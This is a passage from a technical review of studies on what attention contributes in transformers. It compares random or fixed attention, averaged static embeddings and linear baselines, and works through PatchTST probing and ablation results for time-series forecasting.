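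The results differ greatly between tasks. MixiT classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.56% accuracy, compared with 90.55% for a standard transformer. On a retrieval task, where the model has to find an earlier token and return the one associated with it, accuracy fell from 100% with the standard transformer to 11.24% with MixiT. MixiT failed in a similar way on two-step lookups, where the first result determines what to look for next. On Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, log perplexity rose from 2.78 with the standard transformer to 3.73 with MixiT. In natural logarithms, this is equivalent to choosing among about 42 equally likely tokens instead of about 16.

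Retrieval is hard for MixiT because the relevant token's position varies between texts, and its random attention weights don't adjust to that position. A very large feed-forward network might recover the answer, since a random weighted sum can be different for every possible sequence, but it would have to learn separate responses to an enormous number of sums. As with probes, whether the sum is sufficient depends on the network that decodes it.

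The Yelp result is evidence that sentiment classification doesn't need learned attention patterns. The MixiT paper also concludes that sentiment can largely be judged from the token embeddings taken together. The score alone doesn't show this, because random mixing gives each position a different weight. That preserves some word order and lets the feed-forward layers respond to combinations such as "not good". Running an averaged-embedding classifier on the same reviews would test the conclusion directly. Another result in the paper does support it. Adding heads, which gives the model more random ways to combine tokens, improved decimal addition and bracket balancing but made no difference on Yelp.

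They also trained a model in which only the query and key weights stayed at their random starting values. This cost far less. The model came close to a standard transformer on Wikitext and could solve the retrieval task. Its attention weights still depend on the text, because the score for two positions is

    score(i, j)  =  x_i · W_random · x_j

and training can shape the vectors x_i and x_j until the random comparison gives useful scores. The model learned an induction head this way. That is a pair of heads in successive layers that finds the last occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. In one example, a head in the first layer copied the identity of token 83 to the token after it, token 256. When 83 appeared again, a head in the second layer could find 256 by looking for the token that had followed 83.

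Freezing the query and key weights is different from fixing the attention pattern, because attention with frozen weights still depends on the text. A retrieval task needs this dependence, but the query and key weights don't have to be learned.

The roles of attention and feed-forward layers were harder to separate. Freezing the feed-forward layers did the most damage on a memorisation task, but learning the query and key weights also helped. The standard model stored 2.98 bits per parameter, compared with 2.25 when those weights were frozen. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of layer work together to store knowledge.

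A transformer with only its embedding and unembedding trained can fail because of its depth, which has little to do with what the task requires. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that such models succeed on seven tasks, including arithmetic and recall. When the MixiT paper repeated decimal addition with such a model, accuracy was 100% with 2 layers but only 23.53% with 8 and 22.88% with 16. MixiT scored 100% at all three depths.

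The likely cause is that the vectors of different tokens become more alike as they pass through many random layers. The average covariance between them rose from about 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.054 with 32, while in MixiT it stayed near 0.001. Testing only the 16-layer version would have led to the wrong conclusion that addition needs trained inner layers.

### The whole ladder in one set of language models

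Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) come closest to a controlled version of the ladder in *Deconstructing Attention*. They trained language models of about 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens, changing only the attention layers and keeping the number of parameters equal. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of language understanding, where guessing scores 39.9%. They also measured perplexity on Wikitext, where lower is better, and accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

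| What replaces attention | Average accuracy | Wikitext perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward layers with no mixing | 40.0% | 993.5 | 0.0% |
| Fixed weights computed from random vectors | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| Fixed weights computed from one web text | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Weights computed from layer 0 embeddings | 49.4% | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| Nothing (standard attention) | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |

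Xue and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed across inputs by passing the same sequence through the model every time, computing the queries and keys from it, and applying the resulting weights to the actual input text. Training still adjusts the query and key matrices, so the attention patterns are learned, unlike the random ones in MixiT, but they can't change with the input.

The near-chance score without mixing was predictable, because a decoder limited to the current token gives the answers in a multiple-choice test much the same probabilities whatever the question is. Its perplexity of 993.5 is still far better than the figure of about 300,000 for random guessing, because it can learn bigram statistics. Xue and colleagues conclude that token mixing is indispensable, which is true by construction for a decoder on any task that depends on earlier tokens.

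Xue and colleagues report that several of their simpler variants keep over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy, but that figure includes points a model would get by guessing. The standard model scores 12.0 points above chance, and the model with fixed attention weights computed from random vectors scores 8.1, or about two thirds as much. With fixed weights computed from a web text, the model keeps 84% of the standard model's margin above chance.

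Even these shares are uncertain because the standard model was weak. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it scored 56.6%, while always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.4 points above always giving the more common answer. If the standard model can't do a test, any replacement for its attention will look harmless. Science questions separated the models better, with 60.2% for standard attention, 46.4% and 51.2% for the two kinds of fixed weights, and 25.9% without mixing.

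Models with fixed attention weights failed almost completely on LAMBADA. This is consistent with MixiT's failure at retrieval, because LAMBADA often requires the model to find the missing word earlier in the passage.

The variant that computes its attention weights from layer 0 embeddings is especially relevant to embedding-only baselines. Its weights depend only on the tokens themselves, while the vectors it moves come from the current layer. Although its attention varies with the text, it got only 3.3% on LAMBADA, probably because it can't form ordinary induction heads. To find the token that came after an earlier "83", a head needs each token's key to contain information about the token before it, and a layer 0 embedding doesn't.

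Xue and colleagues also tried replacing standard attention in only every second layer. When the replaced layers used fixed weights from a web text, average accuracy was 52.6%, Wikitext perplexity was 38.5 and LAMBADA accuracy was 20.3%. With no mixing at all in those layers, LAMBADA accuracy was 20.8%. The fixed-weight model's 0.7-point lead over standard attention in average accuracy is too small to mean much, but models of this size evidently don't need learned attention in every layer. This fits Hassid and colleagues' finding that half of the attention matrices could be constant.

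### Averaged embeddings against current transformers

The simplest baseline, which uses static word vectors, has become stronger in recent years because researchers now build these vectors specifically to represent whole sentences. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) made one vector for each of 150,000 English words. For each word, they ran 100 sentences containing it through the transformer GTE-base and averaged the word's output vectors. They then removed the directions of greatest variation, which partly encoded style, and trained the vectors so that averaging them over each sentence reproduced the transformer's similarity scores between sentences.

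In *StaRSE*, Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026) built a Russian counterpart by taking the input embeddings of a BERT model and training them further on pairs of neighbouring sentences and other matched texts. Both models represent a text by the average of its vectors and use no attention when they run. The table compares each model with an older or very small transformer and with a stronger one.

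| Task | English static | SimCSE | GTE-base | Russian static | ruBERT-tiny-turbo | GigaEmbeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 68.0 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 56.8 | 55.1 | 76.7 |
| Clustering | 37.1 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 67.5 |
| Sentence similarity | 75.6 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 62.2 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| Reranking search results | 51.1 | 47.5 | 57.7 | 41.9 | 54.9 | 74.0 |
| Retrieval | 32.0 | 21.8 | 54.1 | 39.1 | 48.8 | 81.4 |

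In classification and clustering, averaged embeddings match or slightly beat the weaker transformers in both languages. They trail the stronger ones by about 9 or 10 points in English and 16 to 20 in Russian. The gap to GTE-base is smallest in sentence similarity and reranking (6 to 7 points) and largest in retrieval (22 points). In Russian retrieval, the best transformer leads by 42 points.

The static model's Russian scores are probably slightly too high, because Malashenko and colleagues chose its final training settings using the same benchmark. The English benchmark's summarisation test hardly distinguishes between models. The new static vectors trail GTE-base by less than a point on it, but they also score the same as fastText vectors, which are much worse on everything else.

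Better transformers tend to lose more performance when static vectors replace them. Wada and colleagues repeated their method with several transformers. Static vectors made from SimCSE averaged 48.8 over all 56 English datasets, within a tenth of a point of SimCSE itself. Those made from GTE-base averaged 52.0, compared with 64.1 for GTE-base itself, and those made from the larger GTE model averaged 51.4, compared with 65.4. Hassid and colleagues had found the same tendency with constant attention. An old result that attention adds little to a task may therefore only mean that the transformers of the time used it poorly.

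A transformer helped produce these static vectors, so they are not a purely attention-free baseline. GTE-base used attention to create the vectors that Wada and colleagues averaged, and again to produce the similarity judgments. But attention in the source model may not matter much for the starting vectors. Malashenko and colleagues compared several sources of starting vectors on Russian sentence similarity before any further training. With one dimension-reduction method, input embeddings reached a rank correlation of 0.737 and output vectors averaged over contexts reached 0.733. With another, input embeddings reached 0.768 and output vectors from running each token alone reached 0.648.

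The large gap in retrieval is not all due to attention either. BM25, a search formula that uses no neural network, counts how often a document contains the words of a query and gives more weight to rare words. It scored 46.5 on the Russian retrieval tasks, compared with 39.1 for the static model and 48.8 for the small transformer. The static model averages a document into one vector, which blurs the exact words that BM25 can match. Part of the gap therefore comes from losing information about which words occurred, and keeping that information doesn't require any interaction between words.

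BM25 can outscore transformers on long documents. On a Russian test with up to 8,192 tokens per document, BM25 scored 70.0, the static model 51.7 and the best of six transformers 58.5. When Malashenko and colleagues kept only the first 2,048 tokens, BM25 fell to 34.1, below a small transformer's 48.7.

Judging whether one sentence follows from another is a better test of whether words have to interact, because two sentences can share nearly all their words and still contradict each other. On the Russian version of this task, all five static models scored between 50 and 53, while the best transformer scored 79.6. The static models' scores on the whole benchmark differed by up to 14 points, but better vectors barely improved scores on this task.

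## All the tests on one system, a time series forecaster

The experiments so far used many models and tasks, so when a probe and an ablation disagree, it is hard to know whether the methods measure different things or the systems differ. In a preprint, Kim and Kim avoid this problem by probing, ablating and retraining the same architecture, PatchTST, a small transformer that forecasts numerical series such as electricity use.

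### How PatchTST makes a forecast

PatchTST handles each series on its own. In the main experiments it receives the last 336 values and predicts the next 96:

1. It subtracts the mean of the 336 values and divides by their standard deviation.
2. It cuts the result into 42 overlapping patches of 16 values, with a new patch starting every 8 values. Each patch is one token.
3. It multiplies each patch by a matrix and adds a position vector. The result is layer 0, with 128 numbers per token for five of the datasets and 16 for the other three.
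4. It runs three blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.
5. It joins the 42 final vectors end to end, applies one linear map to get 96 predictions, and undoes the normalisation.

A language model's embedding table can hold learned information about meaning, but PatchTST's layer 0 is only a linear transformation of the input. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, trained PatchTST with the embedding frozen at its random starting values. On all seven datasets they tested, the error was within 0.001 of the error from normal training.

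The linear head takes every token as input, so the model can still combine information from different patches without attention. If all three blocks are removed, the embedding and the head form one linear map from past values to future ones. The embedding-only baseline for this model is therefore a linear regression on the normalised past values.

### What a probe can read after each layer

Kim and Kim trained linear probes to predict properties of a patch from its vector at layer 0, after the attention layer, and after the feed-forward layer. At layer 0, the probes predicted whether a patch ended higher than it began with 94.9% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the dataset.

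The probes did much worse on three other properties: volatility (the variance of the 16 values), roughness (the average squared step from one value to the next) and spectral entropy (low for a clean oscillation and high for noise). Kim and Kim divided each property into four equally common classes, so guessing scores 25%. The probes scored between 27.7% and 54.9%.

Patches of two values show why a linear probe struggles with volatility. The rising patch (−1, 1) and the falling patch (1, −1) are equally volatile, while the flat patch (0, 0) isn't volatile. But the flat patch is the midpoint of the other two, and it remains the midpoint after a linear embedding. A linear probe that scores "volatile" above "calm" for both the rising and falling patches must therefore do the same for the flat patch.

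A feed-forward layer can solve this with two neurons that output zero for negative inputs:

    max(0, x₂ − x₁)  +  max(0, x₁ − x₂)  =  |x₂ − x₁|

The embedding alone is also enough for a probe with a hidden layer. On the four datasets where Kim and Kim tried one, it scored 91% to 99% at layer 0, and neither attention nor the feed-forward layer changed its score by more than 1.4 points. Kim and Kim prefer the linear probe because PatchTST's own head is linear, so it can use only information that a linear probe can find.

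With the linear probe, the first attention layer raised the average accuracy on the three properties by 6.4 points, and the feed-forward layer after it added another 20.4. Later blocks changed little. These figures are baselined scores, so losses from anything a layer made harder to read are already subtracted.

### Removing attention before and after training

Zeroing attention in the trained models raised the average forecast error by 14.4%, while training models without attention raised it by only 2.0%. The table breaks these figures down by dataset. The four ETT datasets record the temperature and load of electrical transformers, every hour (h) or every 15 minutes (m). The probing gains are in percentage points and come from the intact model. The error is the mean squared error of the forecast.

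| Dataset | Probing gain at attention | Probing gain at feed-forward | Rise in error, attention ablated | Rise in error, trained without attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTm1 | 13.5 | 26.1 | 17.6% | 2.0% |
| ETTm2 | 0.2 | 43.0 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| ETTh1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| ETTh2 | −0.6 | 11.1 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Weather | 16.7 | 21.5 | 34.8% | 4.3% |
| Electricity | 11.3 | 23.7 | 22.5% | 3.1% |
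| Exchange rates | 0.1 | 12.8 | 11.4% | −2.6% |
| Traffic | 9.5 | 20.8 | 26.3% | 5.4% |
| All eight | 6.4 | 20.4 | 14.4% | 2.0% |

Ablating attention left the total probing gain almost unchanged. The first block added 26.7 points in the intact model and 27.4 in the ablated one, where the whole gain came at the feed-forward layer. On ETTm1, for example, the feed-forward gain rose from 26.1 to 38.8 points although the layer's weights had not changed. The feed-forward layer could evidently have produced attention's share of the gain. In the intact model, attention is credited with 6.4 points partly because it comes first.

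The unchanged probing total is consistent with the rise in forecast error because the total measures only how easily a linear probe can find three properties of a patch, and a forecast also depends on other information. The 14.4% measures how much the finished model relies on attention, whatever attention supplies, while the 2.0% measures how closely the architecture can match the full model without attention.

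The difference between probing and reliance is clearest on ETTm2, where attention adds 0.2 points in probing, yet ablating it raises the error by 11.4%. The loss of volatility or the other two properties can't explain this increase, because the ablated model's vectors still show them just as clearly.

Attention may carry something on ETTm2 that the probes don't cover, such as how distant patches relate, or the later layers may be reacting to unfamiliar inputs. PatchTST's type of normalisation makes the second explanation likely. Once trained, the model subtracts a fixed average, measured during training, that includes attention's usual output. It still subtracts that average when attention's output is zero, so every vector reaches the feed-forward layer shifted by a constant.

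Retraining removes about 95% of the damage on ETTm2, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. A retrained model has no mismatch between its layers, and it can also learn another way to combine the patches, through the linear head. Replacing attention's output with its mean in the finished model would show how much of the 11.4% comes from the missing constant.

Removing the feed-forward layers from the trained models raised the error by an average of 35.1% per run, compared with 15.7% for removing attention. (The 14.4% above is the rise in the average error, which weights the datasets differently.) Kim and Kim didn't train a model without feed-forward layers, so their results show that these layers suffice without attention, but not that the architecture needs them.

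### When a token holds one value or a whole series

What attention and the feed-forward layers each compute depends on what the tokens contain. Kim and Kim also trained PatchTST with a single value in each token. A feed-forward layer then cannot compute a variance unless attention has brought in values from other tokens. To probe the same 16-value stretches as before, they averaged the vectors of 16 consecutive tokens.

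Attention's gain rose from 6.4 to 10.9 points, and the feed-forward layer's fell from 20.4 to 2.3. Averaging doesn't explain this, because joining the 16 vectors end to end gave the same pattern on the four datasets where this was tried. With two values per token, the feed-forward gain on those datasets returned to between 13.0 and 31.4 points. But the properties are easier with only two values, because volatility and roughness then both depend only on the size of the step between them.

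Ablation gave a different ranking. In the models with one value per token, removing the feed-forward layers still did more damage than removing attention on all four datasets tested. On ETTh1, the error rose by 41.4% without the feed-forward layers and by 5.8% without attention.

The size of the vectors probably also matters. On ETTh1, the feed-forward gain was 23.3 points with two values per token, 16.2 with eight, 3.8 with sixteen and 0.5 with thirty-two. The vectors for that dataset have only 16 numbers, so a token of 16 values already fills them and leaves no spare direction for a new feature. On ETTm1, where the vectors have 128 numbers, the gain fell only from 31.4 to 21.5 over the same range. The three datasets with 16-number vectors also have the smallest feed-forward gains in the main table.

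In iTransformer, another forecaster, each token holds the whole recent history of one variable, and attention exchanges information between variables. In probing, attention gave an average gain of 13.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the feed-forward layer. Part of this difference comes from how Kim and Kim defined the labels, as they acknowledge. They measured volatility on the original series, but iTransformer first rescales every series to the same variance. A token therefore lacks the information that its own volatility label depends on, and only attention can bring in evidence about it from other tokens.

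In iTransformer, ablation showed a smaller advantage for attention over the feed-forward layers. Removing attention raised the error by 18.5%, while removing the feed-forward layers raised it by 14.0%, though the feed-forward removal did more harm on four of the eight datasets. Even where a forecast requires combining information across variables, attention may not be necessary. *OLinear* (2025) reports that a linear module for mixing variables consistently outperformed self-attention in transformer forecasters.

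"Attention" means something different again in CATS, the third architecture that Kim and Kim compared. CATS starts from one learned vector for each future patch. These vectors contain nothing about the current series, and past values can reach them only through attention. Ablating attention raised the error by 132.8%, compared with 6.1% for the feed-forward layers. A large increase was certain in advance, as it is when attention is ablated in a language model that answers from its last token.

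### Why activation patching favours the feed-forward layer

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. Kim and Kim cut each input into chunks of 16 values and shuffled them, which made PatchTST's forecasts worse. They then copied in the output of either the first attention layer or the first feed-forward layer from the run on the original input, and measured how much of the error disappeared.

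Restoring the feed-forward output helped more than restoring the attention output on seven of the eight datasets. On ETTh1, shuffling had raised the error by 0.637. Restoring the feed-forward output reversed 0.202 of that increase, while restoring the attention output reversed only 0.007.

The comparison isn't fair, however. Let x be the embedding, a the attention output and m the feed-forward layer, with a prime for values from the shuffled run. Ignoring normalisation, the vector after the first block is

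    attention restored:       x′ + a  + m(x′ + a)
    feed-forward restored:    x′ + a′ + m(x + a)

The restored feed-forward output, m(x + a), comes from a run with the embedding and attention intact, so it brings back part of attention's contribution as well as information from the original patch. When attention is restored instead, the feed-forward layer still processes the shuffled patch. Activation patching also favoured the feed-forward layer in every test on iTransformer, although probing and the average effect of ablation both favoured attention.

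Kim and Kim therefore draw conclusions only from how much the attention output recovers. That output recovered at most 0.022 on the four datasets where attention had added almost nothing in probing, and 0.036 to 0.229 on the others. This agreement with the probing results depends on the unit. Attention recovered 22% of the damage from shuffling on ETTm2, where its probing gain was near zero, but 8% on Electricity, where the gain was 11.3 points. The ETTm2 figure is some evidence that attention carries information the probes missed on that dataset.

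### What the chosen properties can't show

Kim and Kim chose their three main properties by hand to make the layers' work visible. All three depend on squares of the values within one patch, which suits the feed-forward layer because it processes each patch separately. Attention might produce the larger gain on other properties. Kim and Kim tried three more, including whether a patch's slope agrees with the trend over the previous eight patches. On these, the feed-forward layer had a larger gain than attention on six or seven of the eight datasets.

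A label that depends on two patches doesn't always require attention either. Kim and Kim probed whether a patch resembles the next one. The feed-forward layer raised accuracy by 12.5 points in the intact model and by 18.5 points in the ablated one, where no patch could receive information from its neighbour. This is possible because neighbouring patches overlap, so each already contains half of the next.

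As a control, Kim and Kim drew a new random label for every patch. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this measures only chance performance. They also split the patches into training and test sets at random. Because the input windows started only one time step apart, many test patches were nearly copies of training patches. This is a smaller problem for a linear probe than for one with a hidden layer.

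There is also no proof that PatchTST uses volatility, roughness or spectral entropy to make its forecasts. Kim and Kim tried to remove each property from the vectors after the first block, using the same method as amnesic probing. On the three datasets with larger vectors, this deleted between 33% and 94% of the dimensions. Relative to the amount of activity removed, the deletion harmed the forecasts more than a control with shuffled labels in six of nine cases and less in the other three, so they call the test inconclusive.

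The tests used only one input length and one number of blocks, and each model was trained on a single dataset. Looking mainly at the first block could also mislead in other architectures. In ModernTCN, a forecaster that uses convolutions to mix patches, the mixing step added 13.8 points in the first block but lost 7.9 and 6.2 in the next two, while the feed-forward steps gained 21.2 points over all three. A study of the first block alone would have credited mixing with most of the gain.

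### The linear forecast as an embedding-only baseline

Kim and Kim's experiments leave out the forecast that uses neither attention nor feed-forward layers, but earlier work tested a close substitute. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a single linear layer to predict all the future values of a series from its past values. They compared this layer and two simple variants with five transformers on nine datasets.

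The linear models beat the best transformer in most cases, often by 20% to 50%. On exchange rates, repeating the last known value beat all five transformers. Zeng and colleagues suspected that transformers had looked strong because they had been compared with poor baselines. The older models in those comparisons predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so their errors accumulated, while most transformers predicted every step at once.

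Those transformers used one time step per token, and PatchTST later beat the linear models by using patches. The next table compares Zeng and colleagues' plain linear layer with Kim and Kim's models on 96-step forecasts for five datasets that both studies used. The studies preprocessed the data differently, so small gaps in the results mean little.

| Dataset | Linear layer | PatchTST trained without attention | PatchTST |
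| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.375 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.386 | 0.367 |

On ETTh1 and exchange rates, the linear layer does at least as well as PatchTST, so there is no improvement to attribute to attention or the feed-forward layers, and these datasets can't show what either contributes.

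The other three rows show that the 2.0% figure looks small mainly because a linear forecast is already good. On Traffic, PatchTST improves on the linear layer by 0.043, and 0.019 of that is lost when the model is trained without attention. The loss is 0.005 of a 0.010 improvement on Electricity and 0.006 of 0.025 on Weather. Attention therefore accounts for about a quarter to a half of the improvement over the linear forecast, at least when attention is the last component added.

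Linear models have also improved since. According to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), FITS, which applies one linear layer to the frequencies in a series, matches PatchTST on the standard benchmarks with 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. The same paper mentions the counterargument that transformers help when a forecast depends on outside variables or on relations between series. Experiments on PatchTST can't test this because the model handles each series separately.

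A related dispute concerns forecasters built around a pretrained language model. Tan and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from such systems, and *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) cites their work as evidence that the language model adds minimal value. This test is broader than removing attention alone because it also removes the feed-forward layers and all the pretrained weights, so it can't show which of these the task doesn't need.

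### Do these transformers turn into feed-forward networks?

Liang and colleagues argue that transformers for time series often degenerate into plain feed-forward networks. In their main experiment, they trained forecasters with the attention weights replaced by zeros, equal weights for all tokens, weights that make each token attend only to itself, or learned weights that stay the same for every input. The error mostly stayed the same or fell. On ETTh1, PatchTST's error on 96-step forecasts was 0.404 with ordinary attention and 0.384 with none.

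That improvement may be due more to the standard model in the comparison. In their experiment with frozen embeddings, an ordinary PatchTST reached 0.383 on ETTh1, while Kim and Kim's reached 0.375. The appendix also gives identical figures for PatchTST and iTransformer on five datasets and four forecast lengths, so at least one set must be wrong. Kim and Kim's results are better evidence on PatchTST, and in them leaving out attention made the forecasts slightly worse on seven of eight datasets.

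Results for Timer, a larger pretrained forecaster, help to separate the effect of mixing tokens from the effect of choosing between them. On Traffic, its error was 0.350 with ordinary attention, 0.358 with equal weights and 0.394 with zeros. The corresponding errors on Electricity were 0.133, 0.135 and 0.154. Timer evidently needs to combine its tokens on these datasets, but equal weights do almost as well as weights that adapt to the input. Hassid and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the attention weights of language models with constants.

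The same distinction helps to explain an apparent contradiction with Kim and Kim's ablation. Liang and colleagues also disturbed the attention weights of a trained model, blending them with equal weights and adding noise:

    weights  =  (1 − α) · softmax(scores + noise)  +  α / (number of tokens)

Even at α = 1, where every token gets the same weight, the forecasts hardly changed. Disturbing the feed-forward layers made the forecasts much worse. But equal weights still carry information between patches and give the later layers an attention output, whereas replacing that output with zeros, as Kim and Kim do, does neither. The trained model can depend on having an attention output without depending on the particular weights.

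Equal attention weights can greatly reduce accuracy when a model uses its attention selectively. Liang and colleagues trained a vision transformer with eight blocks to classify small images. Using equal weights in the first four blocks lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 82.1%, and using them in the last four lowered it to 44.2%. Deleting the position vectors cut its accuracy to 32.4%, while PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142. PatchTST's head has separate weights for each patch, so the order of the patches affects its output even without position vectors.

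Forecasters get little from choosing between tokens, for one of two possible reasons. Even a model that chose well might score no better on the benchmarks, as the strength of linear models suggests. Or the models may be unable to learn to choose, as Liang and colleagues believe, because they think the linear embedding gives attention a poor space to work in. But with more complex embeddings, replacing attention with equal weights still did little harm, and they concede that there must be a deeper cause.

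To test whether the model can learn to choose which patches to attend to, Liang and colleagues built an artificial series in which a pulse appears every 80 steps and its height depends on the height of the one before. A good forecaster should attend to the latest pulse. PatchTST gave patches with pulses about as much attention as patches without them, and it often predicted the wrong height even when the rules allowed only one. This favours the second explanation, since finding the right patch does help on this task. However, they don't report any model that solves the task, so the failure could also come from how they trained PatchTST.
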